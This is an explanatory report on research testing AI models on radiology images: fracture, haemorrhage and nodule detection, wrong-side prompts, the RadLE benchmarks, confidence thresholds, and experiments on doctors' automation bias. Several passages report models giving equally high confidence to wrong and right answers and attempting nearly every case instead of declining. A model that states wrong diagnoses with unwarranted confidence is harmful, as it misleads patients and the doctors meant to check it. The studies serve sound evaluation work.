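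ChatGPT had the opposite problem with cancer. The published scores imply that it detected at least 85% of the malignant lesions, so it must have noticed most of them and called them benign. It had trouble judging malignancy, which requires assessing features such as the lesion's edge and the reaction of the surrounding bone.

Claude's 85% for malignancy is not reassuring either, because only about 11% of the X-rays it labelled malignant showed a malignant lesion, as calculated from the same scores. The same calculation gives about 18% for Gemini and about 69% for ChatGPT.

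### Brain haemorrhage by type

The type of bleeding affects how visible it is on a CT scan. Fresh blood looks bright, so a bleed within the brain (intraparenchymal haemorrhage) often appears as a bright patch surrounded by grey tissue. A subdural haemorrhage lies between the brain and the skull, and can be a thin layer right next to bone, which is also bright. Subarachnoid blood spreads through the narrow spaces over the brain's surface.

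In *Diagnostic Role of ChatGPT in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Shankar, Sakalecha and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.3 examined CT images from 276 patients, half of whom had a haemorrhage. It detected 90% of the haemorrhages, with a specificity of 85%. Its sensitivity for each type was lower:

| Type of haemorrhage | Number | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Intraparenchymal (within the brain) | 68 | 88% |
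| Subarachnoid (over the surface of the brain) | 42 | 74% |
| Epidural (between the skull and the brain's outer covering) | 24 | 67% |
| Subdural (beneath that covering) | 52 | 62% |

These percentages depend on more than how visible the bleeds are. GPT-5.3 failed to identify 47 bleeds by type but missed bleeding entirely in only 14 patients, so in many cases it must have detected bleeding but named the wrong type, or found one bleed and overlooked another. It also failed to give the correct side for 28% of the bleeds.

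Wu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Where Are We Now?*, used older models and one CT slice per patient. They selected 40 images of each of five types of haemorrhage and 200 with no haemorrhage. GPT-4o reported bleeding in all 40 images with intraparenchymal haemorrhage but in only 6 of the 40 with subarachnoid haemorrhage. Its specificity was only 58%, so a general tendency to report bleeding could explain some of its success with the obvious type.

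A medical student who looked at the same images also detected only 15% of the subarachnoid haemorrhages. The student's overall sensitivity was 43%, lower than any model's, but the specificity was 95%, which gave the student the highest accuracy. A radiologist would probably have done much better, but subtle bleeds on a single slice are hard for inexperienced people too.

The effect of visibility varies by model. Gemini 1.5 Flash detected 98% of the subdural haemorrhages in this test, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 45% for the student. But Gemini also reported bleeding in 60% of the normal images.

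### Lung nodules

A nodule on a chest X-ray can be hard to see because ribs and blood vessels overlap it. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a study published in August 2026 that used 154 X-rays with one nodule each and 93 with none. The nodules averaged 17 mm in diameter, so many were not tiny.

Only two of the six models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B, were general-purpose, and they detected 6.5% and 7.8% of the nodules. The other four were built or adapted for medical images and detected between 0.6% and 27%, so specialisation alone didn't make models reliable at detecting nodules. All six models were small or old by the time the study appeared, so the study is weak evidence about the leading models.

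In the preprint *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs*, researchers asked models for a concise report without mentioning nodules. This resembles how a patient might ask about a scan, but it is harder than answering "Is there a nodule?", because a model that detects a nodule may still leave it out of the report. According to the abstract, detection was best for obvious nodules and limited for subtle ones. The abstract gives no figures for each grade of subtlety, so these results can't go in the table at the start of this section.

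*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* found a similar contrast between other chest findings when it tested five mostly specialised models on emergency X-rays. Sensitivity was 69 to 87% for an enlarged heart and 2 to 20% for emphysema. An enlarged heart changes the outline of a large structure, while emphysema often causes only a diffuse change in the lungs.

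### A wrong side in the text

Text that accompanies a scan can also lead a model to contradict what the image shows. *Between Accessibility and Reliability* (Gan-Or, Ankol and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with pelvic X-rays from 214 patients with hip fractures confirmed by surgeons. These X-rays show both hips, so the model has to determine which one is broken.

The researchers gave every X-ray to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with several different prompts. In one prompt, they deliberately stated the wrong side. The table shows how often each model gave the correct side.

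| What the prompt contained | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No statement that there was a fracture, and no side | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| No statement that there was a fracture, but the correct side | 86.4% | 93.5% |
| A statement that there was a fracture, with no false information about the side | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| A statement that there was a fracture, on the wrong side | 66.4% | 57.0% |

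Gemini scored higher than GPT-5.4 when the text was correct or neutral, but the false statement reduced Gemini's score by 41 points and GPT-5.4's by 24.

When the prompt named the wrong side, GPT-5.4 still gave the side shown in the image in two thirds of cases, and Gemini did so in more than half. A model that simply repeated the prompt would have scored 0%. A doctor would want a second reader to object when the text contradicts the image, though Gan-Or and colleagues note that trusting a clinical statement can be reasonable because such statements are usually right. A patient who confuses left and right, or copies a mistake from a referral, could get an answer that repeats the error.

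The benefit of correct information is partly artificial, because a prompt that includes the correct side gives the model half of the answer the researchers count as right.

As in the wrist study, every patient had a fracture, so the results don't measure false alarms. Most of the fractures were also fairly obvious. Only 11 of the 81 fractures inside the hip joint capsule were non-displaced. The models were much weaker at classifying the fractures in the detail that surgeons need, though surgeons often disagree about some of those classes.

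### Locating a finding

Some researchers also ask the model where the abnormality is. In August or September 2025, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues divided each chest X-ray into a grid of 64 squares for *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025). They told each model which abnormality was present and asked for the square where it was most prominent. An answer counted as correct if the abnormality, as outlined by radiologists, covered at least half of the chosen square.

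| | Correct square, average for nine findings |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% |
| CNN trained on chest X-rays | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% |
| MedGemma | 17.7% |
| Random choice | 11.9% |

The radiologists and the CNN marked a point instead of choosing a square, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Even the radiologists disagreed with the reference outlines in a fifth of cases.

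GPT-4o did best on findings that are always in the same place. It scored 89% for an enlarged heart, compared with 72% for GPT-5, but it consistently chose squares near the centre, where the heart is. That approach works without a close look at the X-ray, but it fails for findings that can be anywhere in the lungs. GPT-5 scored at least 20 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on four of those, including fluid around the lung.

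When GPT-5 chose the wrong square, it usually chose a plausible part of the body. 6% of its answers were anatomically impossible, compared with 18% of GPT-4o's. For example, both models located one pneumothorax in the shoulder.

Haupt and colleagues also gave the models the harder task of drawing a box around each fracture in the children's wrist X-rays. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the radiologist's box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. At most 0.6% of the X-rays with a fracture met this standard. Some boxes were on growth plates or soft tissue. A patient who asks one of these models to point to a fracture could therefore be shown the wrong place even when the model correctly detects one.

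### Why models miss subtle findings

Researchers often blame reduced resolution. Software may shrink an image before a model processes it, and a thin line can disappear when several pixels become one. Gosai and colleagues, for example, reduced their X-rays to 256 × 256 pixels. Benelli and colleagues suggest that shrinking hid fine bone details in the wrist study, though they did not test this.

Two results suggest that resolution is not the main cause. Kale and Bajwa gave Qwen 100 X-rays with a pneumothorax at 512 × 512 pixels and again at 1,024 × 1,024, and it detected none at either size. Shrinking the images also can't easily explain why it missed the largest pneumothoraces. In the wrist study, the CNN detected 72% of the buckle fractures from images of only 299 × 299 pixels, while the language models received the original files. Resolution could still matter for a model that, unlike Qwen,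 reliably detects large abnormalities but misses thin ones.

CT and MRI scans pose a further problem because each contains many slices. Shankar and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 only four to six slices per patient because of an upload limit, and Wu and colleagues used just one. A radiologist can scroll through neighbouring slices to tell whether a bright line is blood or the edge of a bone, and can also change the window, which is the range of densities shown as shades of grey. Shankar and colleagues used a standard brain window, in which a thin subdural haemorrhage can be hard to distinguish from the skull.

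However, Shankar and colleagues also made the task easier by selecting slices that included the haemorrhage. A full scan would provide more context but also more chances to miss the bleed or raise a false alarm. Neither haemorrhage study tested the same model on both selected slices and full scans, so it is unclear whether the benefit of more context would outweigh the added chances of error.

Training is a more promising explanation. The CNN, a fairly simple program, learned to detect most buckle fractures from X-rays of about 5,000 children, so the wrist X-rays contained enough information to detect them. General-purpose models may have seen few such images with reliable labels. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) similarly argues that mammograms are especially difficult for models without large-scale training on that type of image. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled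 VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models*, which tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on cancer scans, suggests that training on flat images transfers poorly to complex MRI scans.

The companies don't publish their training data, so these results don't show that a shortage of subtle examples in particular is the cause. Medical training doesn't always help. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical versions of the same Qwen model, yet Lingshu detected 86% of the pneumothoraces and HuatuoGPT-Vision detected none. MedGemma was no better at locating chest findings than Gemma, the general model it is based on, until the researchers included three worked examples in the prompt. It then scored 32%, compared with 26% for Gemma.

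A model may also take in some information about a finding but fail to use it in its answer. Kale and Bajwa trained a simple program to predict whether an X-ray showed a pneumothorax from the numbers inside Qwen just before it answered. Given one X-ray with a pneumothorax and one without, the program would rank them correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Qwen itself answered "no" for every X-ray. Developers might be able to improve its detection by changing how it turns this information into an answer, though Kale and Bajwa haven't tried this. Even then, 72% would be too low for a reliable diagnosis.

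## Rare and difficult cases, and the models' confidence in their answers

The question of whether an X-ray shows a fracture has only two possible answers, but in a difficult case the diagnosis could be any of thousands of diseases, and even a doctor may not know what to look for. Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a series of tests from Ashoka University in India, consists of such difficult cases. Its second version also tests whether models can identify the cases they can't diagnose.

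### Fifty difficult cases

For the first version, Datta and colleagues collected images from radiologists and residents at several institutions. Two radiologists selected 50 complex cases (24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays). Both had encountered each kind of case in the past five years, so the test leaves out diseases a radiologist might never see.

In August 2025 the researchers gave each image to five models three times, using the companies' websites with the reasoning modes on. They asked the models for the single most specific diagnosis on one line, with no explanation or expression of doubt. Four qualified radiologists and four trainees diagnosed the same images. An exact diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one half a point.

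| | Score | 95% confidence interval | Agreement between runs (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 75–90% | |
| Trainees | 45% | 39–52% | |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% | 0.53 |
| o3 | 23% | 14–33% | 0.61 |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% | −0.01 |

In a separate test through the developer interface, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score only from 25% to 26%, while its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

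Kappa measures how closely a model's marks agree across runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because it compares marks rather than diagnoses, a model that gives three different wrong diagnoses for the same image counts as perfectly consistent on that case.

Claude's kappa of about zero mostly reflects how consistently it was wrong, rather than erratic behaviour. Suppose a model gets one of 50 cases right on the first run and a different one right on the second. The two runs have the same mark on 48 of the 50 cases, or 96%. But because nearly all the marks are zero, chance alone would produce 96.08% agreement, so kappa is (0.9600 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about −0.02.

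### How GPT-5 went wrong

Datta and colleagues also read the models' reasoning text and sorted the errors into three main categories: perceptual, interpretive and communication. All their examples come from GPT-5.

| Type of error | What GPT-5 did |
|---|---|
| Perceptual: missed an abnormality | Overlooked a ureterocele, a ballooning of the lower end of the tube from the kidney into the bladder |
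| Perceptual: reported one that wasn't there | Described cysts in the normal kidneys of the same patient and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
| Perceptual: put it in the wrong place | Noticed a cyst in the middle of the chest but not that it was inside the heart's right atrium |
| Interpretive: misjudged its meaning | Noticed a raised collarbone, a sign of dislocation at the collarbone's outer end, but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder |
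| Interpretive: stopped too early | Looked only at the pons, part of the brainstem, and diagnosed nerve damage there instead of Joubert syndrome, a rare inherited brain malformation |
| Communication: contradicted its own findings | Described signs of overinflated lungs, then concluded that the chest X-ray was normal |

The researchers also describe four patterns that resemble human biases. For example, GPT-5 tended to diagnose common acute conditions, such as pneumonia, in patients with rare malformations of the lung's blood vessels. As in the journal quizzes, this lowers the model's score but would often be sensible with ordinary patients.

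The error in one of the other examples is partly due to the test's prompt, which asked for a single diagnosis. The patient had two abnormal connections between bones in the foot, and GPT-5 identified both in its reasoning but named only one in its answer.

The paper describes perceptual errors, especially missed abnormalities, as common but doesn't report how many there were. A model's written reasoning may differ from the process that produced its answer, and the researchers present the biases as observed tendencies, not established causes.

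### Gemini 3 Pro and the trainees

In November 2025 the laboratory ran the same 50 cases on a new model, Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 51% through Google's web interface, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). Three runs through the developer interface scored 29.5, 26 and 30 points out of 50, an average of 57%.

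This was a large improvement on GPT-5's 30%, only three months after the first tests. Gemini's lead over the trainees is less certain, because its web score was only 3 points out of 50 higher than theirs and its scores varied by up to 4 points between runs.

The trainees' score is also uncertain. The original paper gives them 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Those figures work out to 56% overall, not the reported 45%. If 56% is correct, Gemini only matched the trainees.

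One of the cases Gemini solved was acute appendicitis. GPT-5's reasoning went back and forth between Crohn's disease and two kinds of intussusception, in which one piece of bowel slides into another, and its final answer was wrong. Gemini located the appendix, described its swelling and the inflamed fat around it, and ruled out five similar conditions. Appendicitis is common, so this case must have been difficult for some reason other than rarity.

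### Points for "I don't know"

The first version of RadLE couldn't test whether the models recognised their own uncertainty, because the prompt told them not to express any. RadLE 2.0, which appeared in summer 2026, lets them answer "I don't know" and asks them to rate their confidence from 0 to 4. It has 200 cases, and the laboratory tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists.

The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a scoring system in which a correct answer with high confidence earns full points, an equally confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

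The maximum is 10 points per case. Suppose model A answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 60% of them right. Model B answers only half, also with full confidence, and gets 80% of those right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 120 cases, +1,200 points | 80 cases, +800 points |
| Wrong | 80 cases, −800 points | 20 cases, −200 points |
| "I don't know" | 0 cases | 100 cases, 0 points |
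| Total | 400 points | 600 points |

Model B scores higher than Model A despite making 40 fewer correct diagnoses. A fully confident answer gains 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, so it raises the score on average only if the probability of being right is above 50%. Suppose A, like B, is right on 80 of the 100 cases that B answers. A is then right on only 40 of the other 100 and loses 200 points on them, a loss B avoids by declining to answer those cases.

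Declining helps only if a model can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong. If A declined 100 cases at random, it would get about 60 of the rest right and score 200, half its original total.

The ranking also depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a confident wrong answer were 5 points instead of 10, A would beat B by 800 to 700. RadLE's equal penalty reflects a judgement about how much harm a confident misdiagnosis does, and a patient with a dangerous disease might want a higher one.

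Someone who answered every case with full confidence would need to be right on about 75% of them, not half, to get the radiologists' score of 988.7 points, and on about 69% to match Claude Fable 5. The actual accuracies may have been different, because readers could decline cases or give lower confidence ratings.

On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model and came close to the radiologists. The same model had trailed them by at least 26 points on the first version, so most of the change probably comes from the new cases, readers or rules. Accuracy is measured over all 200 cases, so a radiologist who sensibly answers "I don't know" gives up any chance of credit for that case, which may have made the gap look smaller.

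Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a third measure, which combines how reliable a model's answers are, how many cases it answers and how well it refers uncertain cases to a specialist. Models with downloadable weights and those built for medicine did much worse than the leading commercial models. They tried to answer nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with medium or high confidence. According to the researchers, several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more cases.

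Newer versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini have come out since, and the laboratory plans to add new models as they appear.

### Using confidence to decide which answers to trust

A hospital could accept a model's answers when its confidence is above some threshold and refer the rest to a doctor. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues tested this in *Answer or Defer?* (2026) on 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans. About a third came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the rest from healthy volunteers. Eight models with downloadable weights had to answer whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

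For the glioma patients, no threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers at or below 5% for any model, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. With an error limit of 10%, Google's Gemma-4-12B could handle 24% of the slices, and every other model could handle at most 2.5%.

Gemma's average confidence shows why a threshold worked so poorly. These figures combine patients and volunteers.

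| Gemma's answer | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour or abnormality | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| No tumour or abnormality | 90.5 | 90.5 |

Gemma gave higher confidence ratings when it reported a tumour than when it didn't, but its ratings were equally high whether it was right or wrong. They were therefore almost no help in deciding whether to trust an answer.

Developers can't solve this by scaling the ratings down. Turning every 97 into a 70 might bring the average closer to the true accuracy, but the slices would stay in the same order, so a threshold would select the same answers as before.

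The models' confidence also hardly changed with the size of the abnormality, even where they were nearly twice as sensitive to larger abnormalities as to smaller ones. A user would therefore get little warning that a small abnormality was harder for the model to detect.

Testing only on healthy people would give a misleading picture of safety. InternVL2.5-8B rarely reported a tumour, so it stayed within the 5% error limit on the healthy volunteers without referring any slices to a doctor. But it missed 58% of the abnormal slices from glioma patients.

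All eight models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they processed one slice at a time. The reference labels counted scars, radiation changes and cavities left by surgery as abnormal. The results therefore can't show how useful Claude Fable 5's confidence ratings would be. However, models also gave high confidence ratings to wrong answers when explaining written reports.

Training may make confidence ratings more useful. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a training method that made a model decline more multiple-choice questions about medical images and give fewer wrong recommendations. Models without this training made recommendations however difficult the questions were. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a medical model trained to rate its confidence in the reports it wrote. On 50 reports, its ratings matched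 three clinicians' judgements better than the ratings from the version without this training did.

### How far difficult cases can be generalised

Datta and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately chose RadLE's cases to find the limits of the models' abilities, so the scores don't measure how often models would misread everyday scans. GPT-5's score of 30% doesn't mean that it would misread 70% of the X-rays patients upload, because many of those are normal or show something common.

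The researchers reply that expert judgement matters most in rare and difficult cases. Doctors seldom need a second opinion on an obvious fracture, and the radiologists and trainees in the laboratory's small survey used chatbots particularly for difficult scans. A model that fails on these scans is of little use to them, however well it does on easy ones. This is a good reason to take the results seriously when considering doctors' use of chatbots, but it applies less to patients, who may upload a scan simply because they have one.

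The margin of error also depends on the number of cases. For a model that is right half the time, it is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 cases and about 7 with 200. GPT-5's 53-point gap from the radiologists in the first version is far too large to be due to chance, but its one-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily be.

The models in the first version also had no patient history, which a doctor asking for a second opinion would normally provide. The radiologists had none either, so the comparison was fair, and they still scored 83%. Leaving out the history prevents a model from using it to work out the diagnosis without reading the image. But the scores may underestimate how well a model would do if a doctor included the history.

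### Routine cases, rare diseases and whole scans

RadM-Bench, a benchmark published in August 2026, avoids several of these problems by including patient histories, everyday cases and whole scans. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 360 English teaching cases from Eurorad and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. It covers ten models, but even the newest commercial ones date from April 2025.

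Each model gave five ranked diagnoses, and two radiologists marked each diagnosis from 0 to 3 for how specific it was. In one case, "angioedema" (a type of swelling) earned 1 point, "angioedema of the small bowel" earned 2, and a diagnosis that also included the inherited deficiency behind the swelling earned 3. The researchers multiplied each mark by 1.0 for a first choice, 0.8 for a second and so on down to 0.2, then counted only the highest result. A complete diagnosis in second place would score 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

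The table shows the commercial models' average scores. "Key images" are ones a radiologist selected, and the whole scans are at the higher of two frame rates.

| Model | Teaching: history | Teaching: history and key images | Routine: history | Routine: history and key images | Routine: history and whole scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
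| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

These scores are low even allowing for the strict marking. A model that always listed the right general type of disease first, without giving its location or cause, would score 1.

All four models did better on the routine cases when given only the history, but key images helped them more on the teaching cases. Teaching cases usually had more images (a median of six, compared with two), and their abnormalities may have been more typical. The models may also have seen some of the Eurorad cases in training, a possibility the researchers didn't test. Language probably doesn't explain the difference, because translating the Chinese histories into English lowered the scores, although the translation may have lost some information.

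Rare diseases weren't consistently harder than common ones. On routine cases with key images, all four commercial models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones. For example, o3 averaged 1.15 on rare diseases and 0.76 on common ones. This group included only 31 rare cases, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

But the result is plausible, because some rare diseases look distinctive. The scoring may also favour them, since their names often include the cause or location. In other tests, models did badly on takotsubo syndrome and benign lung tumours, which are easy to mistake for more common conditions. Rare diseases may therefore be difficult mainly when they resemble common ones.

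The whole scans contained more information than the key images, but all eight models that could process scans at the higher frame rate scored 5 to 31% lower with the whole scans. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better with the whole scan than with no images at all.

This comparison, which the brain haemorrhage studies lacked, suggests that much of the models' accuracy depends on selecting the right slices. However, the researchers converted the scans into compressed video with fixed brightness and contrast, which may have hidden some details.

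*ABRA* (2026) tested newer models that could operate a scan viewer. In one version of the test, the models received the correct findings and only had to enter them. In the other, they had to find the abnormalities themselves. The table shows outcome scores from 0 to 1 for marking abnormalities on the scan and for assigning a BI-RADS category.

| Model | Marking: findings given | Marking: model finds them | BI-RADS: findings given | BI-RADS: model finds them |
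|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 could use the viewer almost perfectly but could hardly ever mark abnormalities without help. Gemini 3 Pro was less reliable at entering findings it was given, but better than both at marking abnormalities it had to find itself.

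## Experiments on doctors who receive a model's advice

The usual safeguard against a model's mistakes is a doctor who checks its answers. This works only if the doctor can tell right advice from wrong, and models' confidence ratings are often little help. To test this, researchers have given doctors cases with a mix of right and wrong advice and recorded which suggestions they accepted. Accepting automated advice too readily is called automation bias.

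### Right and wrong advice on 100 chest cases

Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published one such experiment in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. The cases came from a Korean teaching series, and readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses, according to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*. They first answered alone, then saw a model's suggested diagnosis with a written rationale.

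To produce both good and bad advice, the researchers used two set-ups.

| Model | What it received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Clinical details and a radiologist's description of the images | 76% |
| GPT-4o | The same clinical details and the images, with no description | 27% |

Accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when both the model and the input changed, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the descriptions caused the increase. AuntMinnie credits the descriptions, but GPT-5 is newer and stronger than GPT-4o and might have beaten it on the same input. In the chest study that Omnicuris describes, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 11 points higher with readers' descriptions than with images.

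The main results concern the readers and are given as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies the odds of an outcome, such as a reader accepting a suggestion.

Readers were more likely to accept a suggestion when its rationale was better, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Better rationales had an odds ratio of 1.71 for accepting a wrong suggestion and 0.79 for rejecting a right one. As a hypothetical example, if readers accepted 30% of wrong suggestions with weak rationales, better rationales would raise that rate to 42% (odds of 30 to 70, multiplied by 1.71). If they rejected 20% of right suggestions with weak rationales, better rationales would reduce that rate to about 16%.

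Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). In the same example, that would reduce the acceptance rate from 30% to 19%. Readers who were more confident in their own judgement also accepted fewer wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.80).

The researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so the 1.71 may not be entirely due to the writing. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier to argue for, and readers might have found it tempting even with a poor argument.

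The model's confidence had the strongest association with good use of its advice (odds ratio 3.82), though the association was weaker among experts. This seems to conflict with the tests in which models were equally confident in right and wrong answers. The large difference in accuracy between the two set-ups may explain the conflict. If GPT-4o also expressed less confidence than GPT-5, readers could have told from its ratings that its advice was poor, even if the ratings didn't show which of either model's answers were wrong.

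In one published case, four of five readers accepted a model's wrong diagnosis. The patient was a 50-year-old woman with a lump at the front of her chest wall. She had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, a usually benign growth in the lining of the lung, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma, an aggressive cancer. Its rationale, which scored 4 out of 5 for quality, described a well-defined nodule that extended between the ribs and took up contrast dye strongly but unevenly. A solitary fibrous tumour can have the same features, so a reader could have checked each one against the scan without discovering the mistake.

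In another case, a good rationale led readers to correct their diagnoses. Three of five readers at first misdiagnosed a 61-year-old man with diabetes who had a cough and shortness of breath. The model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, citing a typical ring-shaped pattern in the lung and rapidly growing cavities. All five readers then chose mucormycosis.

### A diagnosis, a list or an argument

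Every suggestion in Seoul came with a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether readers would have done better without one. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared different forms of advice. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to receive no advice or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

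- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis of five diseases, with a short reason for each
- a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis

All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz. Each case had a short text and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis without seeing any answer options. The experiment took place in late 2025 but used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024.

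| Advice | Cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List of five | 13 of 20 | +2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step argument | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only the step-by-step argument improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The gain shrank to 4.6 points when the researchers adjusted for the time radiologists took and the length of the advice and answers. This adjustment may go too far, since an argument could help partly by making radiologists think for longer.

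Spitzer and colleagues found similar benefits for more and less experienced radiologists, whereas in the Munich brain MRI experiment the benefits shrank with experience. But all of Spitzer and colleagues' participants were qualified radiologists, so their experience varied less.

Even with advice, the radiologists did worse than GPT-4 did alone. They corrected some of its mistakes but also rejected some of its right answers. The next table shows how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's first diagnosis. Where there are two figures, the first is for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and the second is for cases where it was not.

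| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Cases with a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90%, 81% | 25%, 31% | 5 |
| List of five | 88%, 75% | 63%, 80% | 7 |
| Step-by-step argument | 91%, 94% | 30% (all explanations incorrect) | 4 |

Radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it came as a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others. In one case, a woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and tumours in her liver and spine. The correct diagnosis was melanoma that had started in the eye and spread. The step-by-step argument gave this diagnosis, but the list left out melanoma and named metastatic carcinoma, sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) and three diseases of the eye socket.

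The comparison is somewhat biased against the list format, because GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format. In three of the seven cases where the list began with a wrong diagnosis, the right one was second. The wrong first choice in those cases may have been unusually plausible.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify a model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when GPT-4 gave its reasoning (30%) as when it gave only a diagnosis (25 to 31%). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a diagnosis alone seems to come mostly from correct advice, since GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned in steps and radiologists accepted its correct answers slightly more often.

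The doctors also seem to have been persuaded by the model's reasoning rather than to have checked it closely. When the diagnosis was right but the argument for it contained mistakes, they followed the advice 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the argument was sound. This did no harm, since the diagnosis was right.

The group given step-by-step arguments still did best after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. But when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally correct, accuracy was 78% with no advice, 90% with a single diagnosis, 96% with a list and 94% with a step-by-step argument. Those percentages imply that only eight cases remained, so the small differences between formats mean little. The results suggest that the format of the advice matters less when the advice is equally correct.

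### Wrong advice planted on purpose

In both experiments, the wrong advice was the models' own mistakes, which may occur mostly in cases that doctors also find hard. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately giving some doctors wrong advice on a case and giving others right advice on the same case.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested this with written breast-imaging reports. They had ChatGPT-4 Turbo invent 15 cases, which two radiologists checked and corrected. Each case came with a statement such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 20%" and a short interpretation. In the wrong version, the estimate was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Twenty residents in Ankara chose a BI-RADS category and the next step, such as a biopsy or routine follow-up. The table shows how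 often they chose the right next step.

| | With a right estimate | With a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First- to third-year residents, all cases | 77% | 45% |
| First- to third-year residents, malignant cases | 92% | 48% |
| Fourth- and fifth-year residents, all cases | 91% | 89% |
| Fourth- and fifth-year residents, malignant cases | 88% | 96% |

The wrong estimates had little effect on the senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. Their share of right answers rose from 88 to 96%, but that is only two more out of 25, which could easily be chance. Among junior residents, a falsely low estimate roughly halved the share who made the right decision about a cancer.

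The residents' median trust in the estimate fell from 4 out of 5 to 2 when it was wrong, so many of them must have suspected a problem. Yet in 19% of the cases where they gave the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still followed the estimate rather than their own reading of the report when choosing the next step.

Experience gave much less protection in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggested category was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The results may differ from those in Ankara partly because Dratsch and colleagues first built up trust. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and only 12 of the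 next 40 were wrong. In Ankara, about half of the estimates were wrong, which gave residents good reason to be suspicious.

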